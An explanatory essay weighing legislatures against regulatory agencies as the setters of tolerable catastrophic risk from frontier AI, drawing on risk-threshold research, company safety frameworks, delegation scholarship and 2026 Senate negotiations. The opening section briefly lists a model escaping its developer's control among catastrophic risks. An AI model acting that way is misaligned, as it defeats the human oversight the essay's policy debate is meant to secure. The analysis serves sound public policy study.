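# Legislatures versus regulatory agencies as the setters of acceptable AI risk

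## What it means to set an acceptable level of AI risk

An acceptable level of risk, or risk tolerance, is the greatest probability and severity of harm that a decision-maker will permit in return for benefits. Governments have long set such levels for dangerous technologies. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites both figures to argue for similar limits on artificial intelligence.

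The AI systems at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Laws often define them by the amount of computation used to train them. Such a model might help someone make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure, or it might escape its developer's control. Laws usually call the risk of very large harm from a single incident of this kind "catastrophic risk."

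In a democracy, two kinds of institution can decide how much of this risk to allow. A legislature, such as the US Congress, consists of elected members and passes statutes. An agency, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), is a specialised public body whose appointed officials carry out statutes. A legislature can write a level of risk into the statute itself, or it can delegate, which means giving an agency the power to make binding rules. A statute that delegates contains a mandate, which sets the standard those rules must meet. US agencies usually make rules by notice and comment, which means publishing a proposal, taking comments from the public, answering them and publishing the final rule. Setting the tolerable risk of an AI catastrophe involves at least three decisions, so asking which institution should set it treats several decisions as one.

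### A value judgment, a translation and an application

Suppose a country decides that the yearly chance of an AI incident killing more than 1,000 people must not exceed 1 in 100,000. This is a value judgment, which no experiment can show to be right or wrong. Someone who expects AI to cure common diseases might accept 1 in 1,000, while someone who expects little from it might insist on 1 in 10 million, even if they agree on every technical fact. Koessler and colleagues identify three trade-offs in such a judgment: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safety measures should count, and how to handle uncertainty in all of these.

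The choice of unit matters as much as the figure. The hypothetical limit covers all AI systems in the country together. If it applied to each model separately, ten models at the limit would have a combined yearly chance of about 1 in 10,000, ten times what the country meant to allow. The aviation limit applies per flight-hour and the nuclear limit per plant, so the total risk each permits grows with its industry.

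Engineers can't directly measure a model's yearly probability of causing a disaster. They can only measure what the model does in tests, so someone has to translate the tolerated level of risk into test results that would mean too much risk. Koessler and colleagues describe doing this by stating the tolerance, building a risk model (a map of the pathways from a cause to a harm), and using it to find the capabilities at which the estimated risk would pass the limit, along with the safeguards that would bring it back down. A capability threshold is a level of ability, set this way, that triggers extra safety measures.

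In the invented country, an agency does this work. Out of the total yearly risk, it allots a 1 in a million chance to a single route, in which one company's model helps amateurs build a biological weapon. Its experts estimate a 1 in 100 chance per year that some group will seriously try this with a model able to guide a novice through the whole process, and a 1 in 100 chance that such an attempt would kill more than 1,000 people. Multiplied together, these give a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the allotted share. To close the gap, safeguards would have to stop 99 of every 100 attempts. The agency can turn this into a rule that a company may release a model that passes the novice test only if its safeguards block at least 99% of attempts to get the dangerous help. The agency uses training compute, the number of calculations performed in training, to decide which models must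 take the test. Compute is easy to measure and a company knows it early, but it is a very imperfect proxy for risk, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter.

In the last stage, the agency applies the standard to a particular model. A company presents a new model that passes the novice test. Testers who try to get round its safeguards succeed in 3 attempts out of 100. The estimated risk is then 3 in a million, three times the allotted share, so the agency withholds approval until the company improves the safeguards. At this stage, officials have to judge facts about one product, such as whether the testers had enough skill and time.

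The three layers are not fully separate. Suppose some of the agency's experts put the yearly chance of a serious attempt at 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 100. By their estimate, the safeguards would have to stop 999 of every 1,000 attempts. When the evidence cannot settle which estimate is right, choosing between them means choosing how cautious to be. A legislature that set the headline number and delegated everything else would therefore still be delegating part of the value judgment.

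Koessler and colleagues call current estimates of AI risk highly unreliable, which also raises serious doubt about relying this heavily on the arithmetic. They recommend using risk limits to help set capability thresholds, basing most decisions on those thresholds, and not treating any risk limit as a strict rule on its own. They still see value in stating a limit. Setting one in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable, though it also gives the company a reason to produce low estimates.

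### Numbers that are easy to mistake for a tolerance

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS of nine state, European and voluntary AI frameworks up to June 2026, shows that US bills define catastrophic risk by more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. These definitions set how severe an event must be to count as a catastrophe, but not what probability of one is acceptable. Suppose one model has a 1 in 10 yearly chance of causing an incident with 60 deaths, and another has a 1 in 10 million chance. Both exceed a 50-death threshold, so the definition gives a regulator no basis for allowing one model and forbidding the other.

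Other figures are coverage thresholds, which determine which models or companies have duties under a law. Those duties may be strict or slight. California's frontier AI statute, SB 53 (text from Counsel Stack), and New York's RAISE Act (text from the New York State Senate) both define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, and a large frontier developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU's AI Act uses a lower figure, 10^25 operations, to identify models that may pose systemic risk. A revenue threshold can cover a developer whose model is harmless and exclude a smaller developer whose model is dangerous.

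Specialists widely accept this division of labour. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) put 98 statements to 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society. The experts widely agreed that training compute alone should not determine whether a system poses unacceptable risk, and generally held that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds by themselves. Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds were a good tool, and they acknowledge that the survey's design may have implied that they were.

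As of December 2026, no jurisdiction appears to have enacted a numerical tolerance for AI catastrophe. Governments and companies promised to work on thresholds at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), there was still no single authoritative and generally accepted set of thresholds in January 2026. One federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), includes an acceptability test that requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, but the test is not numerical and the bill is not law.

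Existing law mostly works through frontier AI frameworks, which are documents developers publish to explain how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires developers who sign it to supply a framework that meets certain criteria, and it accepts estimates of risk in words, such as "moderate" or "critical". California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, so the state enforces a level of risk that the company chose.

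### The levels that developers set for themselves

Sixteen companies committed in Seoul to specifying when severe risks from a model would become intolerable. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper from a technical workshop, describes the resulting frameworks as industry-led attempts to define capability thresholds that would trigger safety measures, such as pausing deployment or tightening security.

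*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the research group SaferAI, is the most detailed study of the companies' frameworks. It scored twelve of them from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The highest scores for defining a risk tolerance were 22% for Meta, 16% for OpenAI and 13% for xAI.

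None of the twelve companies stated a tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. Any figures they gave described the size of the harm. xAI defined catastrophe as more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, and OpenAI defined it as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Neither company said what probability of such an event it would accept. No company documented a process for setting a tolerance, and almost none reported seeking outside guidance or public input.

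The companies were nearly as vague about translating acceptable risk into specific requirements. Most defined their capability thresholds in loose terms such as "meaningful uplift", without saying how much uplift is meaningful. No company committed to a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as the invented agency's requirement that they block 99% of attempts. Anthropic and OpenAI also reserved the right to take competitors' conduct into account. Anthropic reasoned that if a rival had already released an equally dangerous model with weaker protection, Anthropic's own release would add little risk, and it might then lower its safeguards.

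These scores cover only what companies have published. A company may do more in private than it publishes, or less than it promises, and Stelling and colleagues could not check which. They gave credit for describing a process without assessing its quality, and the scoring took a fair amount of judgment. SaferAI had also helped one of the twelve companies, G42, write its framework. But the finding that no framework states a probability does not depend on fine scoring, since readers can confirm it from the frameworks themselves.

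Several frameworks have changed since. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's original policy matched levels of capability to the safeguards that would keep catastrophic risk acceptable, and that the company promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Version 3.0, of February 2026, removed the promise to pause unilaterally, and Anthropic published its reasons at length. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), includes a safety roadmap and published risk reports with provision for external review. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model with "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. An internal group advises on what is sufficient, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance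 Framework*, which covers legal obligations, lets the company define catastrophic risk differently in its own framework than the law does. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that by August 2026 OpenAI was preparing another version of that framework.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., April 2026), a review of the wider literature, gives a similar picture. Developers mostly use capability as a stand-in for risk. A capability threshold captures the possibility of harm, but it often leaves out circumstances that affect how likely the harm is, such as who might want to misuse the model. Developers also judge new models by the risk they add to a baseline, which may be human performance, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. If every company compares its product with its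 rivals' latest, each step can look small while the total risk keeps rising. Developers' frameworks give little guidance on how to add up separate risks, or on whether one unacceptable risk should rule out a model. In aviation, Ziosi and colleagues point out, the FAA rather than the manufacturers decides how often catastrophic accidents may happen.

Companies may have left out the numbers because they preferred the freedom, or because nobody yet knows how to produce good ones. On SaferAI's scale, a company that copied the best existing practice on every point would score 75% on governance, such as risk committees and audits, but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. Stelling and colleagues suggest that mature methods for these tasks may not exist. If so, a public body that took over the translation would lack them too. It could still make the value judgment. A government could declare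 that the most it will accept is a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a thousand deaths, long before anyone can confidently measure a model against that limit.

Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate choice to make that judgment. They count both the EU's legislators and a US president acting by executive order as regulators, so their conclusion favours public authority over companies but does not settle which public authority should decide.

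## Accountability and expertise: the case for each institution

Long before frontier AI existed, American lawyers and political scientists were arguing about which public authority should make choices of this kind. Those who favour legislatures mainly cite accountability, while those who favour agencies mainly cite expertise, though they think agencies are accountable too.

### The case for the legislature

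The argument, assembled from its best-known defenders, runs as follows:

1. How much catastrophic risk to accept is a value judgment, and technical training gives nobody a better claim to make it.
2. People who make value judgments for everyone should answer to those who bear the consequences.
3. Voters can see how legislators voted and can remove them, but they cannot remove agency officials.
4. People who have no way to refuse a risk are owed at least an open debate and a vote by their representatives.
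5. Therefore the legislature should set the tolerance.

Risk limits in other industries support the claim about value judgments. Koessler and colleagues report that the yearly probability regulators accept for an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Some of that hundred-thousandfold gap may reflect real differences in what the activities are worth, but the limits should be much closer together if expertise alone could determine them. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and few seem to have weighed costs against benefits systematically.

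Experts can also build value judgments into calculations that look technical. In *Risk and Rationality*, the philosopher Shrader-Frechette (1991) describes a proposal to count *n* deaths in a single catastrophe as *n*² deaths, because one large disaster disrupts society more than many small accidents. An accident that killed 1,000 people would then weigh as much as a million separate deaths. Accident statistics can't settle whether this weighting is right. Herbert Inhaber, in a study for Canada's nuclear regulator, gave catastrophes no extra weight and concluded that nuclear and coal power were less risky than solar and wind. He also assumed that solar plants needed coal plants as backup, and coal accounted for 89% of the risk he assigned to one type of solar power. Shrader-Frechette objects that Inhaber presented the results as objective.

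Her argument supports democratic control in general, but the case for a legislature in particular depends on elections. The classic statement of that case is Theodore Lowi's *The End of Liberalism* (1969). As James Q. Wilson recounts in *Juridical Democracy versus American Democracy* (1990), Lowi blamed loose delegation for "the atrophy of institutions of popular control", because relations between agencies and interest groups, rather than popular choice, came to determine how officials used their discretion. Lowi wanted the federal government to act only where Congress could write a clear rule, and the Supreme Court to strike down any delegation without clear standards. A drawback of applying this strictly to AI is that, if Congress could not yet write a clear rule on catastrophic risk, the decision would stay with the companies.

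David Schoenbrod, a law professor, made the fullest case against delegation in *Power Without Responsibility* (1993). *Delegation and Democracy* (Schoenbrod, 1999), his reply to critics, explained how a vote creates accountability. Nearly every member can support a bill that promises clean air and jobs. But if a bill limits factories to X pounds of sulphur per ton of product, someone can move to change X to Y. Members then have to take sides, and local newspapers report how they voted. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 passed almost unanimously. One of the few provisions members contested was the one that directly imposed a duty, requiring makers of new cars to cut three pollutants by 90%. Elsewhere in the Act, members could claim credit for the goal and leave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to take the blame for the costs.

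Schoenbrod's distinction is a problem for the simple proposal that Congress should write a risk limit into law. If a statute capped the yearly chance of an AI disaster at 1 in 100,000, no company would know what it had to do until someone translated the number into requirements, and no member would have voted to impose a visible cost on anyone. By Schoenbrod's reasoning, such a limit is closer to the promise of clean air than to the 90% cut, even though it is a specific number. Members would become answerable by voting on something like a requirement that safeguards block 99% of attempts at misuse. Decisions of that kind also take the most technical knowledge, so the accountability argument favors having legislators make the choices they are least equipped to make.

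Voters may also fail to hold incumbents to account. In *Discounting Accountability*, Stephanopoulos sets out four conditions for doing so: voters must know the incumbents' records, form judgments about them, attribute responsibility correctly and vote accordingly. He finds that these conditions typically fail, partly because voters know little and partly because party loyalty biases their judgments. Schoenbrod answers that voters need not read statutes, since open fights over hard choices make news.

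Voters cannot judge a limit on catastrophic risk by its results. If the true yearly chance of disaster were 1 in 1,000, a two-year term would pass without one about 99.8% of the time, compared with about 99.998% if the chance were 1 in 100,000. A reckless legislature and a careful one would therefore almost always have the same record at the next election. Voters would have to judge the limit itself, which is at least possible if members have voted on it in public.

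Peter Schuck, another law professor, thinks voters already put too much pressure on elected officials. In *Delegation and Democracy* (1999), a comment on Schoenbrod with the same title, he argues that legislators with short terms focus so much on the next election that they neglect problems whose solutions require sacrifices now for gains later. Gersen and Stephenson likewise argue in *Over-Accountability* (2014) that effective accountability mechanisms can backfire. Preventing a rare disaster fits Schuck's description well, since the sacrifices come early and success is invisible.

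The argument from consent starts with the difference between risks people choose and risks others impose on them. An individual can give up diet drinks, to use one of Shrader-Frechette's examples, but can't opt out of a pandemic that someone started with a model's help. Even where individuals can consent, she sees a dilemma. The workers best able to give informed consent to a dangerous job are educated and have other options, so they usually refuse it. Those who accept often do so because they are poor or don't understand the danger. Appalachian coal miners, for instance, had few other employers to turn to.

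A vote by elected representatives might stand in for the consent that individuals cannot give. According to the political scientist McCubbins, opposition to delegation stems from the belief that only consent expressed through an elected legislature can justify coercion. But *Democracy as Uninformed Non-Consent* denies that democracies can convey consent at all. Someone who votes against a law must still obey it. People in other countries, who could also die in an AI catastrophe, have no vote in Congress. These objections do not defeat the more modest claim that a public debate lets at least some of the people at risk hear the reasons and object before the decision. Defenders of agencies say agencies can offer this too.

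### The case for the agency

The opposing argument also has five steps:

1. The evidence on rare disasters has gaps that only judgment can fill, so nobody can separate the choice of a tolerance cleanly from the work of estimating risk.
2. Filling those gaps well takes technical knowledge and sustained attention, which legislators lack.
3. Agencies must explain their rules and respond to public comments, while legislatures need not.
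4. Voters elect the president, who oversees the agencies.
5. Therefore an expert agency should set the level of risk, under a broad mandate from the legislature.

The physicist Weinberg gave the classic account of these gaps in *Science and Trans-Science* (1972). Weinberg called a question "trans-scientific" if it is a question of fact that can be put in scientific terms but that science cannot answer. One example was whether 150 millirems of radiation raises the mutation rate in mice by half a percent. Regulators at the time accepted a yearly dose of about 170 millirems for groups of people living near nuclear plants, but answering the question directly, with 95% confidence, would require about 8 billion mice. Another example was the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident, which engineers might estimate at 1 in 10 million per reactor per year. If that estimate were right, even running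 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years to check it would produce only about one accident on average.

Weinberg also argued that science cannot predict how particular individuals will behave, citing President Kennedy's need to predict what Khrushchev would do in the Cuban missile crisis. Estimates of AI misuse depend on similar predictions because they include the chance that some group will try to build a weapon. In a letter replying to Weinberg, also headed *Science and Trans-Science*, Harvey Brooks separated questions that science can never answer from those it cannot answer yet. How much a model helps a novice may be a question of the second kind, since researchers can run trials, but whether a particular group will attack next year may remain unanswerable.

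Weinberg, however, wrote that scientists have "no monopoly on wisdom" on such matters. He thought their job was to say where science ends, and that where people disagree about values, the decision had to be political. He also thought public argument had made American reactors safer than Soviet ones, which had lacked containment shells until shortly before he wrote, though he admitted that other influences could explain the difference. Because these decisions mix facts and values, whoever sets the tolerance needs both technical knowledge and a claim to speak for the public, so the mixing doesn't by itself favour agencies.

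Agencies have the stronger claim to expertise. Schuck argues that policies usually fail because Congress did not foresee how the details of implementation would defeat its purpose, and rarely because agencies misunderstood that purpose. The missing information tends to emerge once an agency proposes a specific rule and the people affected respond. With AI, much of the relevant information is also secret. Koessler and colleagues note that companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments hold intelligence on malicious actors and on society's weak points. An agency could combine the two more easily than a legislature debating in public, though its reasoning would be harder for outsiders to check.

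Stephen Breyer, a judge who later joined the Supreme Court, offered the best-known plan for putting experts in charge in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993). According to Zubler's (1994) review of the book, Breyer found regulation of small risks highly inconsistent. One aviation rule cost about $100,000 for each life it saved, while a hazardous waste rule implied spending $4.2 billion to prevent one death. At a toxic dump in New Hampshire, an extra $9.3 million was spent to make the soil safe for children to eat on 245 days a year instead of 70, although the site was a swamp where no children ate soil. Sewage disposal rules meant to save one life every five years would have caused two cancer deaths a year by encouraging the burning of waste.

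Breyer blamed the failures of risk regulation on a vicious circle in which the public misjudges risks, Congress overreacts, and scientific uncertainty makes the resulting rules look arbitrary, so public trust falls and pressure for stronger action grows. His remedy was a small, prestigious group of civil servants, insulated from politics, who would gain experience in several agencies and set priorities across government. He denied that this was undemocratic, arguing that Congress and the public could follow one group with published criteria more easily than a mass of separate decisions.

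At Breyer's confirmation hearings in 1994, Senator Joseph Biden called him "presumptuous and elitist". Zubler thought coordinating existing agencies was sensible but objected, more narrowly, that officials might impose a single answer where people could weigh the risk for themselves. Another review titled *Breaking the Vicious Circle* argued that some of Breyer's supposed problems were policies reflecting other values, and that the public might be right when a risk is uncertain. That last objection is especially strong for AI, because comparing the cost of saving a life requires a fairly reliable estimate of how many lives a rule will save, and no such estimate exists for AI catastrophes. Breyer's evidence also counts against agencies as they were, because part of the waste he described came from regulators' own zeal, which he called "tunnel vision". His examples support a better-designed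 agency more than they support delegation in general.

Supporters of agencies also point out that agencies have duties that legislatures do not. Legal Planet's *The Misleading Argument Against Delegation* (2016) observes that Congress can legislate without explaining itself or producing evidence. An agency making a rule by notice and comment has to answer the public's comments. Schuck adds that participating in rulemaking usually costs less than lobbying Congress, and that people can see how a policy affects them only when an agency proposes exact terms. Those terms give citizens more to respond to than a general promise in a statute does. But commenters don't get a vote on the rule, and companies can afford to comment more than most people can.

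Jerry Mashaw made the democratic case for agencies in *Prodelegation: Why Administrators Should Make Political Decisions* (1985) and again in *Greed, Chaos, and Governance* (1997). In passages of the later book that Schoenbrod quotes, Mashaw argues that voters choose representatives for their general outlook, which they can learn without seeing votes on detailed rules. Broad delegation also lets a newly elected administration change policy in line with what voters want. Elena Kagan's *Presidential Administration*, written before she joined the Supreme Court, similarly argued that presidential control makes agencies more accountable and more effective.

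Schoenbrod replies that responding to voters is different from taking responsibility. Presidents do not have to sign agency rules in public, so they can disown them. Voters also choose a president on war, the economy and much else, so they can hardly punish one for a single rule. Members of Congress face fewer issues that matter in their districts. If a vote moves 5% of a district's voters to the challenger, the margin shifts by ten points. This contrast is persuasive for a rule that would close a local factory, but weaker for a national limit on AI risk, which would be a leading issue in very few districts.

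Mashaw also used Arrow's theorem, a mathematical result about voting, to argue for delegation. With three or more options, a majority may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so no option beats all the others. In his view, delegating the choice to an administrator breaks the deadlock. Schoenbrod answers that members' preferences mostly line up from left to right, which prevents such cycles. Preferences about risk limits line up naturally, since a member whose first choice is 1 in a million will normally prefer 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. If every member's preferences follow this pattern, the limit favoured by the middle member beats every alternative. Cycles could return when a bill combines the limit with unrelated matters, but Congress doesn't need to delegate the number merely because its members disagree about it.

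Appeals to democracy may not decide which institution should set acceptable AI risk. Kahan (1999) argues that people hold several competing conceptions of democracy, each stressing a different good, so such appeals cannot settle which delegations are acceptable. Candeub (2021) treats delegation as a matter of degree and would have Congress make the big decisions and the executive the smaller ones. On that view, Congress would set the acceptable level of risk, because experts have the weakest claim to decide value judgments. An agency would turn that level into tests and apply them, because legislators know least about that work.

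It is hard to tell which decisions are big. In the earlier example of the invented country, adopting the more pessimistic experts' estimate would tighten the safeguards exactly as much as cutting the tolerated risk to a tenth of its level. If Congress set the tolerated risk but did not say how cautious to be when experts disagree, it would leave the agency a decision as big as its own.

### What AI researchers and campaigners have asked for

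Writers on AI have mostly argued about whether companies or public bodies should set the standard, and have said much less about which public body should. Koessler and colleagues, who include legislators among "regulators", mention public consultation as a way to bring citizens into the decision. Either a legislature or an agency could use it.

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, divide the labour more precisely. A "competent authority" first sets an acceptable probability of failure and the conditions under which the system will operate, which they call a normative act. Statistical tests then produce an upper limit on the system's actual failure rate, which either meets the published standard or doesn't. EU law usually applies the term "competent authority" to administrative bodies, but the scheme would work just as well if a parliament set the acceptable probability.

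Levy and Perl's separation of values from measurement works best where testers can sample failures. They demonstrate it on an automatic braking system, using tools that estimate how often random disturbances lead to errors. An authority could set the acceptable failure rate for such a system and leave most of the rest to engineers. The method excludes deliberate attacks, including the misuse of a model to build a weapon, and it relies on a statistical assumption that does not always hold, for example in some tests of language models. Weinberg's problem remains for AI catastrophes, because testers cannot observe enough of them to estimate their probability.

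Campaigners have been less specific about who should decide. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter to Senate leaders in which 20 organisations and five individuals asked Congress to "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards. They wrote on September 16, after what they called a summer of incidents involving AI agents. The word "empower" suggests delegation, but the signatories named no agency and did not say whether Congress should first set the acceptable level of risk. They also asked that states keep the power to go further than federal law, which would give state legislatures a role in the decision.

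The signatories wrote that AI companies had repeatedly broken the public's trust and that concern about AI was rising, but they cited no survey. Distrust of companies would not show whom people do trust. A similar problem arose in the older debate over delegation. Schoenbrod cited polls in which large majorities said that government had escaped their control. Schuck replied that Americans had probably always said so, and that such answers reveal little about delegation. Breyer was encouraged by the public's high confidence in the military, which suggested to him that an insulated, expert organisation could earn trust by performing well.

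A new AI agency would start in a less favourable climate. Thomas (2026), in *Legitimacy and the Problem of the Administrative State*, describes a surge of attacks on the legitimacy of agencies over the past two decades, of a kind not seen since the 1930s. These attacks come from critics and scholars, whose views the wider public may not share. To learn whom the public would trust, a pollster would have to ask people to compare the same risk limit set by a vote in Congress and by an expert agency. A poll that offered only "government" or "companies" would be as ambiguous as the campaigners' letter.

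## Why legislatures avoid voting on lives against benefits

The case for giving the decision to a legislature assumes that its members are willing to make it, which many political scientists doubt. A vote on how many deaths to risk for a technology's benefits exposes each member to blame, and members have several ways to avoid such a vote.

### Why a stated number is dangerous to a politician

The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians usually care more about escaping blame for unpopular decisions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found a similar asymmetry in gambling experiments, estimating in 1992 that people weigh a loss a little more than twice as heavily as a gain of the same size. Politicians who sponsor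 a policy that helps and hurts voters equally would therefore tend to lose support.

Politicians get especially little credit for preventing disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Healy and Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparation, even though a dollar of preparation saved an estimated $15 in later damage.

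Voting for a numerical risk limit adds to a legislator's political danger. Suppose a senator votes to cap the yearly chance of an AI incident that kills 1,000 people at 1 in 100,000. On average, that permits one death per century. An opponent can still run an advertisement claiming that the senator voted to let AI companies kill 1,000 people. The senator would then have to explain the probability to voters, while a colleague who voted for "reasonable" safety would not. A stricter cap would not solve the problem, because any figure above zero permits some deaths. Zero is politically safe, and Congress chose it in 1958 when it passed the Delaney Clause, which banned food additives found to cause cancer.

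Agencies are also attacked for the values they put on lives. In an analysis of a proposed air pollution law, the EPA included an alternative calculation that valued the lives of people over 70 at 37% less than those of younger people. Critics called this the "senior death discount", and the agency's head, Christine Todd Whitman, abandoned it in 2003. The agency took most of the blame, although Congress had left it to decide how to count the benefits of clean air.

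### What a legislator gains by delegating

In *Legislative Choice of Regulatory Forms* (1982), Morris Fiorina explained when legislators benefit from leaving a hard choice to an agency. Voters then connect the results less closely with Congress, so members get less of the blame but also less of the credit. Delegation is attractive if it reduces the blame more than the credit.

Suppose a safety rule brings a senator's voters benefits worth 10 and costs worth 6, and voters weigh costs twice as heavily as benefits. Voting for the rule directly gives the senator 10 minus 12, a net loss of 2. Delegating the rule to an agency has the same effect on voters, but if the senator then keeps 80% of the credit and only 40% of the blame, the result is 8 minus 4.8, a net gain of 3.2.

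In an earlier book, *Congress: Keystone of the Washington Establishment* (1977), Fiorina argued that members who create an agency can also win gratitude later by helping constituents who have trouble with it. A senator could vote for an AI safety agency, claim credit for protecting the public, and then complain on behalf of a local developer whose model the agency has delayed.

There is some experimental evidence that delegation reduces blame. James, Jilke and colleagues (2016), in *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure*, asked 1,000 people in England about badly maintained streets. Participants blamed local politicians less when they read that a unit inside government managed the work than when they read that the politicians did. Reading that a private firm managed it did not have this effect. Badly maintained streets are far less serious than a pandemic, however, and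 voters might be less forgiving after a catastrophe.

Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt offered a less cynical explanation in *Tragic Choices* (1978). They distinguished deciding how much of a scarce, life-saving good to provide from deciding who receives it. A society that openly limits the total admits that it will let some people die for the sake of other goals, which conflicts with its belief that life is beyond price. Societies therefore look for procedures that hide the conflict, and change them when it becomes visible. In the 1960s, a committee in Seattle chose which patients would receive scarce kidney dialysis, partly by judging their worth to the community. The committee became notorious, and in 1972 Congress extended public funding to almost everyone with kidney failure.

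Setting the tolerated level of AI risk corresponds to deciding how much of a scarce medical treatment to provide, while approving a particular model is closer to choosing which patient receives it. On Calabresi and Bobbitt's account, legislators who avoid stating a tolerance may be protecting a value their voters share, as well as their own seats. But hiding the choice also prevents the public from objecting to it.

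### Experiments on trading lives for money

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested how people react when someone openly weighs lives against benefits. He uses the term "taboo trade-off" for exchanging something sacred, such as a life, for something ordinary, such as money, and "tragic trade-off" for a choice between two sacred things, such as two lives.

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock and colleagues described a hospital administrator deciding whether to save a five-year-old boy who needed a liver transplant. Depending on the version, the alternative was to keep $1 million for the hospital's other needs or to save another child who needed a transplant. The versions also differed in which option the administrator chose and whether he decided quickly or after long thought.

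Participants condemned the administrator for choosing the money over the boy. They also thought worse of him if he saved the boy after thinking for a long time than if he did so immediately, as though it were wrong even to consider the money. When he had to choose between two children, they thought better of him if he took a long time to decide.

Trading lives for economic growth is taboo, so weeks of open argument about how many lives to risk could anger voters even if the legislature ended up choosing a strict limit. This is a problem for people who want legislatures to set the tolerance for AI risk because they debate in public. Members would be safer presenting the decision as a tragic choice between the lives AI might take and the lives AI-designed medicines might save. That framing would be honest only to the extent that medical benefits were really at stake.

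A limit on AI risk would probably cause less anger than the transplant case did. That case involved one named child facing death, while a limit on AI risk concerns a small chance of harm to people nobody can identify.

W. Kip Viscusi's *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000) examines a decision closer to those regulators face. Mock jurors judged a car company that had decided against a safety improvement. They tended to punish the company more if it had first compared the cost of the improvement with the value of the lives at risk. They also punished it more when it had placed a higher value on each life, apparently because they used the company's figure as a starting point for their own awards.

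The closest large test of how people judge politicians on such trade-offs seems to be *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis* (2021), by the psychologists Jim Everett, Clara Colombatto and colleagues. In the experiment, almost 24,000 people in 22 countries judged leaders who took different positions on dilemmas in the COVID-19 pandemic. Leaders who endorsed sacrificing some people to save more, for instance by giving younger patients priority for ventilators, lost trust. Leaders who wanted to help everyone equally, whatever their nationality, gained it, so participants did not reject all calculation about lives. But none of the leaders put a price on a life or stated an acceptable chance of mass death, so the political damage from doing either remains a guess.

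### Delegation as a way to obtain expertise

Legislators may also delegate because they know too little. David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran made this argument in *Delegating Powers* (1999), comparing Congress to a firm that can make a part itself or buy it from a supplier. Writing detailed policy in committee takes time and knowledge. Congress needs less of both if it leaves the work to an agency, but agency officials may pursue goals Congress does not share.

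Epstein and O'Halloran measured how much discretion Congress gave the executive in more than 250 major laws passed after the Second World War. Congress delegated more on technically complex subjects and less when the opposing party held the presidency. It also kept most control over tax policy. Blame avoidance alone can't easily explain these patterns. Taxes impose highly visible costs, so members who cared only about blame should have been eager to delegate them. They should also have been eager to leave hard choices to a president of the other party, whom they could then attack.

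The finding about complexity is more ambiguous. Complex subjects such as drug safety are often ones where a mistake can kill people, so a wish for expertise and a fear of blame would both lead legislators to delegate. The two motives differ more clearly over who decides how much risk is acceptable. A legislator who only wanted expertise could set the tolerable chance of disaster and let an agency turn it into tests, while one who feared blame would want above all for the agency to set that chance.

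### The Senate talks of September 2026

The US Senate had an unusually strong reason to act in September 2026. Early that month, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten human existence. Solender (2026) pointed out in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so any law would require support from both parties. Three senators were already negotiating one: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the talks.

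Reuters reported on September 11 that US Senate negotiators were considering a bill that would place a "duty of care" on developers of the most advanced AI models (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). Developers would have to design these models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators wanted the government to be able to block the release of unsafe models, and companies to be able to challenge a block in federal court. The bill would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks.

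Three days later, a second Reuters report gave more detail. The commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its products. But Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, could not establish what would count as "reasonable". The interpretation of that word would determine how much risk was acceptable. If a developer left a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of disaster, the secretary and the courts might or might not consider its steps reasonable.

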